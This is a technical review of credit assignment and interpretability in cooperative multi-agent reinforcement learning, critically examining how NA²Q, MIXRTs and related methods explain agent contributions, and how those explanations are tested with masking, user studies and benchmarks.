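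The order makes sense because the distant agents did nothing useful at that step. Their credits need not be 0, since they also cover prey those agents may catch later. In a battle between two groups of three Marines, one Marine faces away from the enemy, out of range, and gets a credit of 0.84. Wang, Gu and colleagues treat this as roughly 0 and as confirmation that SHAQ recognises an agent that isn't contributing. Nobody calculated the Marine's actual Shapley value, so there is nothing to compare 0.84 with. They also report nearly equal credits when all three Marines act optimally, but VDN, QMIX and QPLEX gave nearly equal values there too.

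### What a plain sum learns

For VDN's sum there is an exact formula for the credits. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, derived the values that minimise the squared training error. If every agent can see the whole state, they are

$$Q_i(s, u_i) = \mathbb{E}\big[y \mid s, u_i\big] - \frac{n-1}{n}\, \mathbb{E}\big[y \mid s\big] + w_i(s), \qquad \sum_i w_i(s) = 0$$

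The first part is the average training target $y$ when agent $i$ takes this action and its teammates act as they usually do. The second part subtracts most of the overall average. The third part, $w_i(s)$, can take any values that add up to 0 across the team.

In the box game with all four combinations equally frequent, the average reward is 0.5 when agent 1 lifts, 0 when it doesn't, and 0.25 overall. With $w_i = 0$, lifting is worth 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375 and not lifting is worth −0.125. When both agents lift, the model's total is therefore 0.75, while the actual reward is 1. A model with a term for the pair could fit the game exactly with single-agent terms of 0 and a pair term that is 1 when both lift and 0 otherwise.

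The next table compares these values with the other standards. The default action for the difference reward is not lifting or not eating.

| Credit for each agent when both act | Box game | Food game |
|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | 1 | 0 |
| COMA, if each acts half the time | 0.5 | 0 |
| COMA, if each always acts | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Best sum, with $w_i = 0$ | 0.375 | 0.625 |

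Wang, Ren and colleagues point out that their formula resembles a difference reward, because it compares an action with a baseline. The factor $(n-1)/n$ keeps enough of the average for the individual values to add up to the team's value. If every joint action earned 1, COMA would give every agent 0, while the sum with $w_i = 0$ would give each agent $1/n$. They consider this more meaningful, since it assigns all of the reward to the agents. Q-learning does need the values to add up, but this also gives credit to agents that did nothing. The onlooker in the box game shows how much:

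| How often each lifter lifts | Lifter's value for lifting | Lifter's value for not lifting | Onlooker's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.333 | −0.167 | 0.083 |
| 90% | 0.360 | −0.540 | 0.270 |
| Almost always | 0.333 | −0.667 | 0.333 |

As the lifters improve, the onlooker's credit rises from 0.083 to one third, although it never helps. Each agent then gets the same share, as in SHAQ's solution for optimal actions.

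The differences in credit between an agent's own actions are much more informative than the agent's overall level of credit. At first, lifting is worth 0.5 more than not lifting. At the end, when the other lifter can be relied on, it is worth almost 1 more. The onlooker's actions all have the same value, which is correct because nothing it does matters.

The formula assumes that the agents choose their actions independently while collecting data, with every action having some chance of being chosen, and that each agent can identify the state from its own observation. StarCraft units with limited sight don't meet the second assumption. Wang, Ren and colleagues think a general formula is unlikely to exist without any assumptions. Still, an explanation that fails in the box game is unlikely to be reliable in a harder game.

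### Moving credit without changing the total

The term $w_i(s)$ formalizes the problem in the opening example, where moving 10 points between two VDN agents changed neither the total nor their choices. The training error does not depend on $w_i(s)$.

NA²Q has a similar freedom because its credit weights always add up to 1. Adding the same number $c$ to every function $f_i$ and $f_{ij}$ adds exactly $c$ to the weighted sum, and subtracting $c$ from the baseline cancels it. If NA²Q's functions and baseline include additive constants, as neural network layers usually do, adjusting those constants produces this change exactly. The credit weights and the joint value stay the same at every step, and so does the training loss.

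The contributions can change completely. This table shows the earlier three-agent example after subtracting 3 from every function and adding 3 to the baseline.

| Term | Credit weight | Original contribution | Contribution after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.193 | 0.385 | −0.193 |
| Agent 2 | 0.071 | 0 | −0.213 |
| Agent 3 | 0.071 | 0.071 | −0.142 |
| Agents 1 and 2 | 0.071 | 0 | −0.213 |
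| Agents 1 and 3 | 0.524 | 1.048 | −0.524 |
| Agents 2 and 3 | 0.071 | −0.090 | −0.302 |
| Baseline | – | 0.500 | 3.500 |
| Total | – | 1.914 | 1.914 |

The pair of agents 1 and 3 has the highest contribution in one version and the lowest in the other. Agent 1 has the highest of the three single contributions before the shift, and agent 3 has the highest afterwards. Both versions would choose the same actions. The sign of a contribution in NA²Q therefore has no fixed meaning, and neither does a ranking of contributions that have different weights.

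In practice, separate training runs appear to reach similar constants. For the ten models that Liu and colleagues trained on `3s_vs_5z`, the plotted single-agent curves have a standard deviation of 0.124, which is small next to the kiting agent's contribution of 1.089.

The agreement among the ten models makes the explanations repeatable, but it doesn't show that the constants are right. The models may agree because they all start from similar small random weights. Starting several models with a baseline 3 points higher would test this. If their curves settled lower and the models did just as well in battle, that would show that the constants depend on the starting point.

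### Single effects inside pair terms

Credit can also move between an agent and a pair. Suppose the team's value is $2Q_1 + 2Q_2$, with no interaction between the agents at all. Leaving the credit weights aside, an additive model could write this in any of the following ways:

| Agent 1's term | Agent 2's term | Pair term | Pair's share when $Q_1 = Q_2 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2Q_1$ | $2Q_2$ | 0 | 0% |
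| $Q_1$ | $Q_2$ | $Q_1 + Q_2$ | 50% |
| 0 | 0 | $2Q_1 + 2Q_2$ | 100% |

A reader of the last version would conclude that the agents achieve everything by working together, although each adds the same amount whatever the other does. In NA²Q, the credit weights somewhat restrict moving part of a function from an agent's term to a pair's term. The weights vary from step to step, so such a move usually changes the total unless the weights change as well. Without that change, the total stays exactly the same only where the weights of the two terms keep the same ratio.

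Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in additive models generally in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*. They count an effect as an interaction only if single-input functions cannot represent it. A pair function is pure if it averages to 0 along every row and column of its heat map. The functional ANOVA, an older statistical method, breaks a model into such pure parts, and for ordinary data there is only one way to do so.

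Lengerich and colleagues calculate the parts by taking averages out of the pair function. In the box game, for example, the pair function starts at 1 if both agents lift and 0 otherwise, and all combinations of actions are equally frequent.

1. When agent 1 lifts, the pair function averages 0.5 over agent 2's actions. When it doesn't lift, the average is 0. The algorithm moves these averages to agent 1's function. The pair function is now 0.5 if both lift, −0.5 if only agent 1 lifts, and 0 otherwise.
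2. It now averages 0.25 when agent 2 lifts and −0.25 when it doesn't. The algorithm moves these averages to agent 2's function.
3. Agent 1's function still averages 0.25, which moves to the baseline.

The result is a baseline of 0.25, plus 0.25 for each agent that lifts and minus 0.25 for each that doesn't. The pure pair function adds 0.25 if the agents do the same thing and subtracts 0.25 if they do different things. When both lift, these parts add up to 1, and the pair function accounts for a quarter of the total instead of all of it. If some combinations are more frequent than others, the algorithm repeats the steps until all the averages are 0.

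The pure interaction in the food game has the same size but the opposite sign. It is −0.25 when both agents eat, which shows that only one of them needed to.

Purification changed what people would conclude from real models without changing the models' predictions. In a model of house prices in California, the original interaction between latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed this error, which came from the separate effects of Los Angeles and San Francisco. It also significantly changed the single effects in models trained on data about criminal reoffending.

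NA²Q needs this treatment more than most additive models because its design prevents its pair functions from being pure. Suppose two agents' values vary independently. A pure pair function must average 0 over agent 2's values, whatever agent 1's value is. In NA²Q, raising agent 1's value never lowers the pair function, so if it raises the function for some of agent 2's values, the average rises too and can't stay at 0. The only pure pair function possible in NA²Q is therefore 0 everywhere. Values in a real battle are correlated, which allows some exceptions, but a pair contribution will generally include effects that belong to one agent alone.

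For the attacking Stalkers on `3s_vs_5z`, Liu and colleagues say the high contribution of agents 1 and 3 as a pair shows the advantage of modelling interactions. But some of that contribution could come from agent 1 having a good shot, and that part would remain if agent 3 were doing something else.

An analyst could purify a trained NA²Q model without retraining it. The algorithm needs functions that are constant within blocks, and NA²Q's are smooth, but Lengerich and colleagues note that one can first approximate a smooth function with blocks. For each pair, the analyst would divide the heat map into small cells and count how often recorded battles fall in each cell. Purification would then split the pair function into four parts:

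$$f_{ij}(Q_i, Q_j) = g_0 + g_i(Q_i) + g_j(Q_j) + h(Q_i, Q_j)$$

At each step, the analyst would multiply all four parts by the pair's credit weight, add the $g_i$ part to agent $i$'s contribution and the $g_j$ part to agent $j$'s, and report only $\alpha_{ij} h$ as the pair's contribution. The total would change only by the error due to the cells. If the analyst also moved the average of every single-agent function into the baseline, the functions could no longer be shifted by $c$.

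The purified credits would still depend on which battles were counted. If each agent in the box game lifts 90% of the time, the outcome when both lift splits into a baseline of 0.81, 0.09 for each agent and 0.01 for the pair. The pair's part was 0.25 in the same game when the agents lifted half the time. Purified effects measure departures from the average, so a well-trained team that almost always cooperates would appear to cooperate very little. Lengerich and colleagues recommend using the true distribution of the data and found that different choices sometimes changed the effects dramatically. For NA²Q, the analyst would have to decide whether to include steps when one agent is dead, which are numerous for the kiting Stalker.

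### Weights and contributions

MIXRTs has no pair terms and no baseline, so these particular exchanges can't occur. But in the MIXRTs paper, Liu and colleagues explain its credits through the weights, which have other problems.

After an agent dies, the survivors' weights can rise simply because the softmax makes all the weights sum to one. On `2s3z`, if Zealot 2's weight fell from 0.226 to 0.05 and no other agent's score changed, Zealot 1's weight would rise from 0.163 to 0.201, slightly above an equal share. The ratio between two survivors' weights isn't affected, because it depends only on their two scores. A rise in Zealot 1's weight relative to Zealot 0's therefore can't be explained by the drop in Zealot 2's weight alone.

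The data may also say very little about the weights. If two agents in MIXRTs both have a value of 8, their weighted average, $Q_{tot}$, is 8 whether their weights are 0.5 and 0.5 or 0.9 and 0.1. Raising agent $i$'s score changes the joint value at a rate of

$$W_i\,(Q_i - Q_{tot})$$

which is 0 when the agent's value equals the average. The training error then gives no direct reason to prefer one weight to another. The weights mean most when the individual values are far apart, so a plot of weights should include those values.

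NA²Q's weights come from attention, and there are reasonable arguments for and against treating attention weights as explanations of a model's output. One argument in favour is that the model uses the weights to calculate $Q_{tot}$. Changing a weight changes $Q_{tot}$, unless its term equals the average of the others, and performance fell when Liu and colleagues removed the attention.

A weight is not a contribution, and many sets of weights can give the same result. With three agents, a single step has six weights, which only have to add up to 1 and produce the right total. If very different weights would have given the same value, it is hard to say that these particular weights explain it.

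Fewer alternative sets of weights are possible over a whole battle, because one attention network has to produce suitable weights at every step. An analyst could measure how many fewer by freezing the rest of a trained NA²Q model and training a second attention network to reproduce $Q_{tot}$ as closely as possible with weights as different as possible from the originals. If it succeeded, readers would have little reason to attach much importance to either set. If the total became much less accurate whenever the weights changed, the original weights would be a better guide to how the model values the team.

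### Comparing totals instead of terms

All these ways of moving credit leave $Q_{tot}$ unchanged, so comparing totals avoids the problem. An analyst can replace one agent's action with a default, recalculate $Q_{tot}$ and report the change, which is the model's estimate of a difference reward.

In the earlier three-agent example, shifting all the functions by 3 changes agent 1's own contribution from 0.385 to −0.193, but the total still drops by 1.330 when agent 1 takes the worse action. Moving effects between single and pair terms doesn't change this drop either. The terms still help show where the drop comes from. The same comparison works for MIXRTs if the analyst recalculates the weights, which depend on the individual values.

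This removes the ambiguity in the credits but not the model's errors. In the food game, NA²Q's best fit is 1.25 when both agents eat and 0.75 when one does, so the model's difference reward is 0.5 for each agent, while the true one is 0. In a battle, the training data may also contain few examples of the alternative action in a similar situation, so the model's estimate for that action may be poor.

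An analyst could check the model's credits with a simulator by saving the game at a chosen step, forcing one agent to take the default action, and letting the team play on with its trained networks. The analyst would repeat this enough times to average out chance, and do the same with the actions the team really took. The average difference in total reward is the effect of the agent's action compared with the default. Checking three agents at each of 100 steps, with 32 repeats for each, would take 9,600 partial battles, plus another 3,200 for the actions the team really took. That is a lot of computation for StarCraft, but it would be easy to do for a small grid game.

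Level-Based Foraging is particularly suitable because the food levels determine which agents are needed for a meal. Suppose agents of levels 1, 2 and 1 surround food of level 3, and all three eat. The agent of level 2 is essential, since the other two have a combined level of only 2. The meal would still happen if either agent of level 1 left, but not if both did. If the meal is worth 1 and the default is not eating, the difference rewards are 0, 1 and 0, and the Shapley values are 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. An experimenter could set up thousands of such meals, with different levels and positions, and compare these known values with the credits from NA²Q and MIXRTs.

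## Do tests on features and people support the explanations?

Liu and colleagues tested MIXRTs by hiding parts of the agents' observations and by asking 20 people to rate the credits. For NA²Q, they checked whether separate training runs produce similar curves. They did not compare their credits with contributions known in advance.

### How MIXRTs ranks features

To find out which features matter to an agent at a given step, Liu and colleagues calculate

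$$I(o_i^t) = \sum_j P^j(o_i^t, h_i^{t-1})\, w_o^j$$

where $j$ runs over the lowest inner nodes of a tree, $P^j$ is the probability of reaching node $j$, and $w_o^j$ holds that node's weights on the observation. A feature gets a high importance if it has large positive weights at the nodes the agent is likely to reach. A tree of depth 3 has four such nodes. The formula ignores the weights at the three nodes above them and the numbers in the leaves.

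Those omissions matter even in the small two-level tree from the earlier example, where distance is $d = 0.5$ and health is $g = 0.8$. The table compares the formula with the slope of the tree's output, which is how fast the output changes as a feature rises.

| Feature | Importance by the formula | Slope of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 2.19 | 1.85 |
| Health | 1.34 | 0.18 |

The output is only a tenth as sensitive to health as to distance, although the formula rates health about 60% as important. More health raises the output at the right child, but it also gives more weight to the left half of the tree, where the average leaf value is lower. This second effect cancels about two thirds of the first, and the formula leaves it out because it occurs at the root.

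The sign of an importance is also arbitrary. The left child has the score $3d - 2$ and the leaves 2 and −1. Changing the score to $-3d + 2$ and swapping the leaves doesn't change the tree's output, because the probabilities of going left and right also swap. But it changes the importance of distance from 2.19 to −2.19. With several nodes, the size can change as well. If an agent reaches two nodes equally often and a feature has a weight of 3 at both, its importance is 3. Flipping one of the nodes in this way changes the importance to 0.

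Liu and colleagues link the negative sign of the importance given to a dead Zealot's health to the Zealot no longer playing an active role. But a model that made identical decisions could give the same feature a positive importance.

### Masking the top and the bottom of the ranking

A flawed formula can still produce a useful ranking of features, and Liu and colleagues tested their ranking. At every step they ranked the features, replaced a percentage of them with zeros and let the agents choose again. If the ranking is good, hiding the most important features should hurt performance much more than hiding the least important ones. The table shows the percentage of battles won. On `3m`, three Marines fight three Marines.

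| Share masked | `3m`, least important | `3m`, most important | `2s3z`, least important | `2s3z`, most important | `5m_vs_6m`, least important | `5m_vs_6m`, most important |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 63.4 | 63.4 |
| 5% | 100.0 | 83.5 | 100.0 | 93.9 | 49.0 | 13.4 |
| 10% | 96.8 | 63.8 | 100.0 | 41.2 | 41.8 | 0.0 |
| 20% | 82.2 | 12.9 | 71.0 | 3.2 | 15.5 | 0.0 |
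| 30% | 48.4 | 0.0 | 46.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The gap between the two ends of the ranking is large on all three maps, and it is the best evidence in either paper that an explanation is related to how the agents behave. The tests also mask few features. The parameter counts in the MIXRTs paper imply that an agent on `3m` observes 30 numbers, so masking 10% hides three.

The results for the least important features are less convincing. On `5m_vs_6m`, masking the bottom 5% lowers the win rate by 14 percentage points, masking the bottom 10% eliminates a third of the wins, and masking the bottom 30% reduces the win rate to zero. Liu and colleagues nevertheless write that performance stays relatively stable when they mask these features and that the win rate doesn't fall to zero.

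One possible reason is that the map is harder. Five Marines can beat six only if they make few mistakes, so slightly worse decisions might lose many battles on this map and none on `2s3z`. Another possible reason is that the ranking puts some useful features at the bottom. The paper does not specify whether the ranking uses the sign of the importance or only its size. If it uses the sign, the "least important" features include those with large negative weights, which can affect a decision as much as large positive ones.

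Liu and colleagues report no control in which they masked features at random, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop in wins from masking the top-ranked features is due to the ranking. If the agents still won 95% of battles on `3m` with a random 10% of features masked, the fall to 63.8% would show that the formula picks out unusually important features. If they won only 70%, the formula would be little better than chance at finding important features, and would mainly be useful for finding ones that the agents can do without.

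### What a zero means to a Marine

In the StarCraft challenge, all of a unit's entries in an agent's observation are zero when the unit is dead or out of sight. Hiding all of an enemy's entries by setting them to zero therefore falsely indicates that no enemy is there. Hiding only some of them creates a situation that never occurs in the game. For example, if the distance is zero but the enemy is still marked as visible, the enemy appears to be standing exactly where the agent is. Setting an agent's own health to zero makes a living Marine appear dead.

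Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, warn that simple masking can take a policy outside the states it learned from and make the resulting attributions unreliable. Their method, which calculates Shapley values for features instead of agents, averages the policy's output over the states that are likely given the features that remain visible:

$$v(C) = \sum_{s'} \Pr(s' \mid s_C)\, \pi(s')$$

Here $C$ is the set of visible features, $s_C$ their values and $\pi(s')$ the policy's output in state $s'$. An analyst would hide an enemy's health in this way by replacing it with values recorded when the rest of the observation was similar.

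A feature can also look unimportant just because it was already zero, since masking it then changes nothing. Late in a battle, many entries are zero because their units are dead. A random control should therefore mask only nonzero entries, or at least include a count of the masked entries that were already zero.

The win rate is also hard to interpret because it combines the effects of a whole battle. Masking an observation changes the memory that the trees use at the next step, and all the agents act on masked observations at once. A test of single decisions would be easier to interpret. The analyst would take a recorded step, replace one feature with a plausible value and check whether the agent still chooses the same action. Repeating this over many steps would show how often the decision depends on that feature.

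### Where an NA²Q agent looks

NA²Q's observation masks highlight features without any ranking formula. In the foraging games, Liu and colleagues found that the masks highlight food the agent can see. But the masks are trained to reproduce the observation, and the agent's decision does not depend on them.

The agent's recurrent network can affect the mask through one connection: the encoder that leads to the mask takes in the network's memory as well as the current observation. The mask can therefore contain traces of what the network has stored. But a network can store a fact without using it in its next decision, so these traces are weak evidence about what drove the action.

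When Liu and colleagues replaced the encoded histories with the global state in the calculation of the credit weights, performance became slightly worse. This supports using the encoder to calculate credits, but it doesn't test the masks, which come from the decoder.

One could test the masks directly by giving the agent the masked observation and counting how often it still chose the same action, compared with masks that have equally high entries in random places. If the agent chose the same action much more often with the real masks, they would at least mark information sufficient for its choice. A second test would train new masks alongside agents whose action networks have random weights. If those masks also highlighted the food, they would reflect the game rather than the agent's reasons.

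### Ten training runs and the name "Agent-2"

An explanation would be of little use if it changed completely with every training run. Liu and colleagues conclude that NA²Q is robust because the curves from their ten models on `3s_vs_5z` had a standard deviation of only 0.124.

The plots compare each agent with the agent of the same number in the other runs. But all three units are Stalkers with the same abilities, so an agent's number does not determine its role. Agent 2 may learn to lead the Zealots away in one run, and agent 3 may do it in another. If the roles were random, agent 2 would lead the Zealots away in only about three of the ten runs.

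Liu and colleagues attribute agent 2's many low values to its kiting and early death, which makes sense only if agent 2 does the kiting in most runs. It may, since starting positions could make one Stalker the natural choice, and agent 2's plot differs from the other two, as it should if roles are consistent. However, they don't report who kited in each run. Counting how often each agent kited in the recordings would settle this. If the roles varied, the analyst could sort the curves by role before averaging them.

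A small standard deviation can't replace that count, because if the model learns nearly the same curve for all three Stalkers, the curves will agree across runs even when the roles change. The standard deviation also covers only the single-agent curves on one map. Liu and colleagues report none for the pair functions, even though these distinguish NA²Q from simpler mixers and credit can move between them and the single-agent functions.

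As a stability check for MIXRTs, Liu and colleagues plot how the importance of an agent's own health varies over 32 battles, separately for each action. They find that health is slightly less important when agents move than when they attack, and much less important when they do nothing. On `2s3z`, health is more important for Zealots than for Stalkers.

Some of this stability comes from the design. The weights are fixed after training, and the probabilities of reaching the four lowest nodes add up to 1. A feature's importance in one tree is therefore an average of the same four numbers, weighted by those probabilities, and stays between the lowest and the highest. Liu and colleagues find that feature importances are similar for the three Marines on `3m`, which they connect with the Marines' similar roles. But the Marines share one set of trees, so their importances would be similar in similar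 situations anyway. Training several MIXRTs models and comparing their rankings would be a harder test, though the flipped nodes described above could make the rankings differ even if the models behaved identically.

### Twenty people rate the credits

In the MIXRTs user study, 20 participants looked at frames from StarCraft battles with each agent's credit beside them. They rated how reasonable the credits were from 1 to 5, where 1 meant misleading, 3 meant somewhat related to the picture, and 5 meant well aligned and exceptionally helpful. The study used 22 frames for each of three methods, and participants didn't know which method they were rating.

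| Method | Average helpfulness |
|---|---|
| MIXRTs | 4.05 |
| VDN | 3.26 |
| QMIX | 3.00 |

Participants also spent the least time on the MIXRTs frames. Hiding the methods' names was a sensible precaution. The 0.79-point lead over VDN is considerable on a five-point scale.

These scores measure plausibility. The participants could see which units were near an enemy, but they could not tell what each unit had contributed. If someone ignored the model and made up high credits for the units closest to the fighting, those credits would probably score well. A faithful credit could also score badly. On `3s_vs_5z`, a non-expert might think the kiting Stalker was running away and object to its high credit.

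The comparison may also have put QMIX at a disadvantage. The paper does not specify which numbers accompanied the VDN and QMIX frames. If they were the individual action values, participants rated QMIX without seeing its mixer's weights. The comparison in the NA²Q paper also left out these weights.

### Why the degrees of freedom look wrong

Liu and colleagues used an analysis of variance to check whether the differences could be due to chance. This test compares the differences between the methods' average scores with the scatter of the scores within each method. They report $F(2, 57) = 33.40$ with $p < 0.0001$, so chance alone would very rarely produce such large differences.

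The numbers in brackets are the degrees of freedom. The first is the number of methods minus one. In an ordinary analysis of variance, the second is the number of independent measurements minus the number of methods. Here the second number is 57 and there are three methods, so the calculation seems to have used 60 measurements, one average for each of the 20 people with each method.

The paper describes 20 people who each scored every result, so each person contributed three of the 60 averages, one per method. A generous participant is likely to give all three methods higher scores than a strict one. An analysis for repeated measurements accounts for this and has $(3-1)(20-1) = 38$ degrees of freedom. Using 57 would be correct if 60 people had each rated one method.

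The error probably doesn't overturn the result. The ordinary analysis counts differences between generous and strict people as noise, and removing that noise usually makes a difference between methods clearer. Only the individual scores could confirm this, and some of them may be missing. If 20 people each gave 22 whole-number scores, every average would be a multiple of 1/440, but none of the unrounded averages in the preprint (4.0485, 3.2640 and 2.9979) is. The paper mentions no exclusions.

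The choice of frames is a more serious limit, because the study would cover only 22 moments per method even with thousands of participants. If all the MIXRTs frames came from one trained model, we couldn't tell from the scores whether another training run would produce equally convincing credits.

### How much there is to read

The participants saw only credits. Liu and colleagues explain in a footnote that they left out the features because the overwhelming number of them might frustrate non-experts. So the study did not test the decision trees, which are the main reason to call the agents in MIXRTs readable.

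An estimate of how much there is to read shows why. Each of an agent's 224 decision nodes assigns a weight to every feature, and 96 of those nodes lie on the most likely paths. The table counts only the weights on the observation, not those on the memory and the previous action. The last column gives the reading time, assuming one second per weight.

| Map | Features observed | Weights in all 224 nodes | Weights on the likeliest paths | Time to read those paths |
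|---|---|---|---|---|
| `3m` | 30 | 6,720 | 2,880 | 48 minutes |
| `2s3z` | 80 | 17,920 | 7,680 | 2.1 hours |
| `MMM2` | 176 | 39,424 | 16,896 | 4.7 hours |

That is the time for one decision by one agent. The trees stay the same from step to step, so a patient reader could learn them once, but the paths through them would change. In practice people would need a summary, and Liu and colleagues provide one in the importance formula. Its faults therefore matter more than they would for a single small tree.

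Liu and colleagues also argue that MIXRTs is easier to understand than QMIX because it has fewer parameters (62,736 compared with 124,179 on `MMM2`). But VDN has only 39,250 on the same map, and that doesn't make its recurrent network easier to read. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) uses the number of leaves as a stand-in for interpretability, but acknowledges that controlled user studies are still needed to find out which measures match human understanding.

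### Liking an explanation and using it

Recent user studies give good reasons not to rely on ratings. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents to play Ms. Pacman with four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. They showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked which goal each agent was pursuing. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

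| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of the next 40 rewards | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action in words | 28.7% |
| Saliency map, which highlights influential parts of the picture | 22.5% |

The forecast did well mainly on the agent that was trying to lose a life, which was the only one with negative rewards. For every goal, the most common answer from people who saw the saliency map was wrong. The saliency map result is a reason to be cautious about NA²Q, because people read its observation masks in much the same way.

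Participants also rated how easy each explanation made the task and how well they understood it. Neither rating correlated with the accuracy of their answers. When the explanation described the next action, more confident people were right less often. Identifying a goal is a different task from judging a credit, so the accuracy figures don't apply to MIXRTs. But given these results, a helpfulness score of 4.05 is weak evidence that people understood anything about the team.

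An explanation can also help people more than their ratings suggest. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) compared a new kind of summary of how several robots divide their tasks with an older one, and each participant used both. With the new summary, people answered more questions correctly about which robots could do a task and in what order the tasks had to happen, but their ratings showed only a limited preference for it. The study suggests they may have been more used to the older summary's flowchart style.

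Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that ratings show people's opinions of an explanation and that researchers should also measure what people can do with it. Decision trees suit such tests well. In a study by Qian and colleagues, participants receive a game state and a simplified policy, such as a decision tree, and work out the agent's next action by hand. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants watch two agents on a rescue mission, judge whether a written explanation is reasonable and helpful, and predict the agent's next move, which lets researchers compare opinion and understanding in the same people.

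None of these studies tested an additive mixer or an ensemble of soft trees. A similar test for credits could show people a frame from a battle and ask which unit's action mattered most to the result. Researchers could find the right answer by replaying the battle many times with each unit's action changed. Some participants would see the real credits, some would see the same credits shuffled among the units, and the rest would see only the frame. If participants who saw the real credits didn't answer correctly more often than those who saw only the frame, the credits, however reasonable they looked, would not be helping people understand the team.

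## What does readability cost in performance?

The NA²Q and MIXRTs papers both conclude that their readable models perform about as well as opaque ones, or better. Measuring how readability itself affects performance would require swapping one readable part for an opaque one and keeping everything else the same. Most of the published comparisons instead compare complete methods. Neither paper compares the two readable designs with each other, although all three NA²Q authors also worked on MIXRTs. The NA²Q paper remarks only that earlier readable models, including the soft trees of the MIXRTs preprint, "do not achieve exciting performance".

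### NA²Q against nine other methods

Liu and colleagues compared NA²Q with nine other Q-learning methods on two foraging tasks and 12 StarCraft maps. They trained each method five times from different random starting points, for about 1 million steps in foraging and 2 or 5 million in StarCraft. They tested each method on 32 episodes every 10,000 steps.

Some of the nine methods have not come up before. QTRAN replaces the monotonic condition with penalties that push the agents' own choices towards the best joint action. Weighted QMIX gives some training errors more weight than others. CDS gives agents an extra reward for behaving differently from one another. NA²Q takes its causal argument from DVD, the deconfounded value decomposition method. Liu and colleagues report their results as curves, without a table of final values, so this table gives their own descriptions of the results.

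| Method | Foraging, compared with NA²Q | StarCraft, compared with NA²Q |
|---|---|---|
| VDN, QMIX | Slower to learn | Good on some Easy and Hard maps, poor on Super Hard maps |
| QTRAN | Slower to learn | Poor |
| Qatten | Slightly lower reward | Falls short on Super Hard maps |
| QPLEX | Lower reward for the first 500,000 steps | Weaker |
| Weighted QMIX | Nearly the same | Weaker |
| DVD | Better than QMIX | Matches NA²Q only on `2c_vs_64zg` |
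| CDS | Fails | Unstable, especially with few agents |
| SHAQ | Nearly the same | Matches NA²Q only on `corridor` |

NA²Q's lead was most striking on `6h_vs_8z`, where almost all the other methods failed to learn an effective strategy. QPLEX can represent every joint value that NA²Q can and many more, yet it did worse, so that extra capacity was evidently not enough to raise the win rate on these maps.

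On this evidence, making NA²Q readable did not reduce its performance. But its mixer also receives the agents' encoded histories, which QMIX's mixer does not. This extra information could explain NA²Q's lead over QMIX. If so, an opaque mixer with the same information might do as well or better.

### What each part of NA²Q adds

Liu and colleagues also removed or changed one part of NA²Q at a time on three Hard and Super Hard maps. Without the attention, NA²Q performed only slightly better than VDN, even though it still had the curves and the pair functions. Most of its advantage over VDN on these maps therefore seems to depend on credit weights that change with the situation, and these weights don't make the mixer much harder to read.

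The slightly weaker version that uses the global state instead of the encoded histories was still consistently better than Qatten, whose mixer has no curves or pairs. This is the paper's closest test of the additive functions alone, because neither mixer uses the encoded histories, but the two also calculate their attention weights differently.

The trade-off between readability and performance is clearest in the test of interaction order. Liu and colleagues compared versions of NA²Q with single-agent functions only, with pairs, and with groups of three, and performance improved at each step. They still chose pairs as the best compromise, so they gave up some performance to keep NA²Q readable, at least on the maps they tested. They show the results as curves and don't state the size of the loss.

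### NA²Q as a baseline

Xu and colleagues trained NA²Q again as one of nine baselines for QCoFr, their mixer built from continued fractions. They used the same two combinations of agents and food in foraging, six maps from the StarCraft challenge and three scenarios from its successor, SMACv2, with five runs each. QCoFr did about as well as the best methods in foraging and better than the others on almost all the StarCraft maps. NA²Q still performed well in the complex battles. The repetition is useful but not independent, since two of the NA²Q authors took part, and its results are again shown only as curves.

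Xu and colleagues attribute NA²Q's lower performance to its lack of interactions among three or more agents. Their tests partly support this. Increasing the depth of QCoFr's fractions from 1 to 2, which adds interactions between pairs, improved performance considerably on `2c_vs_64zg` and `3s_vs_5z`, but increasing it further made performance worse. On `6h_vs_8z`, the best depth was 6. If the best order of interaction really varies this much between maps, stopping at pairs lowers performance only a little on some maps and more on others.

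Another version of QCoFr kept only functions of single agents and did much worse, particularly on `6h_vs_8z`. This counts against Qatten's argument that first-order terms are enough.

Other differences between the two methods also affect the comparison. Xu and colleagues chose QCoFr's depth separately for each map (2 on three maps, 4 on `5m_vs_6m` and 6 on the two Super Hard maps), while NA²Q used pairs on every map. On `2c_vs_64zg`, the learning team has only two Colossi, so NA²Q's single pair function already covers the whole team, and any gap must have a cause other than its restriction to pairs.

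The encoder also affects performance. NA²Q trains its encoder to reproduce the agent's observation, while QCoFr trains a different one to predict each agent's best action from its memory while keeping as little other information as possible. When Xu and colleagues put QCoFr's encoder into NA²Q, its results on three Super Hard maps improved, though not to QCoFr's level. NA²Q's mixer was still a sum of curves and heat maps, so readability did not cause that part of the gap. NA²Q's own encoder may also explain part of its lead over QMIX, because QCoFr beat QMIX even at depth 1, which Xu and colleagues attribute to QCoFr's encoder.

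### Trees in Spread and StarCraft

Liu and colleagues tested MIXRTs against VDN, QMIX, QTRAN and QPLEX, training each method eight times. In Spread with three agents, every method except QPLEX learned to cover about 95% of the landmarks. With four or five agents, MIXRTs reached a steady 80% to 90% within 4 million steps, while the other methods' results fluctuated widely.

They suggest that the linear structure of MIXRTs makes it easier to learn a consistent assignment of one landmark to each agent. VDN's mixer is also linear, but VDN was among the methods that fluctuated. So if linearity helps, it does so only in combination with something VDN lacks, perhaps the changing credit weights or the trees that replace the agents' networks.

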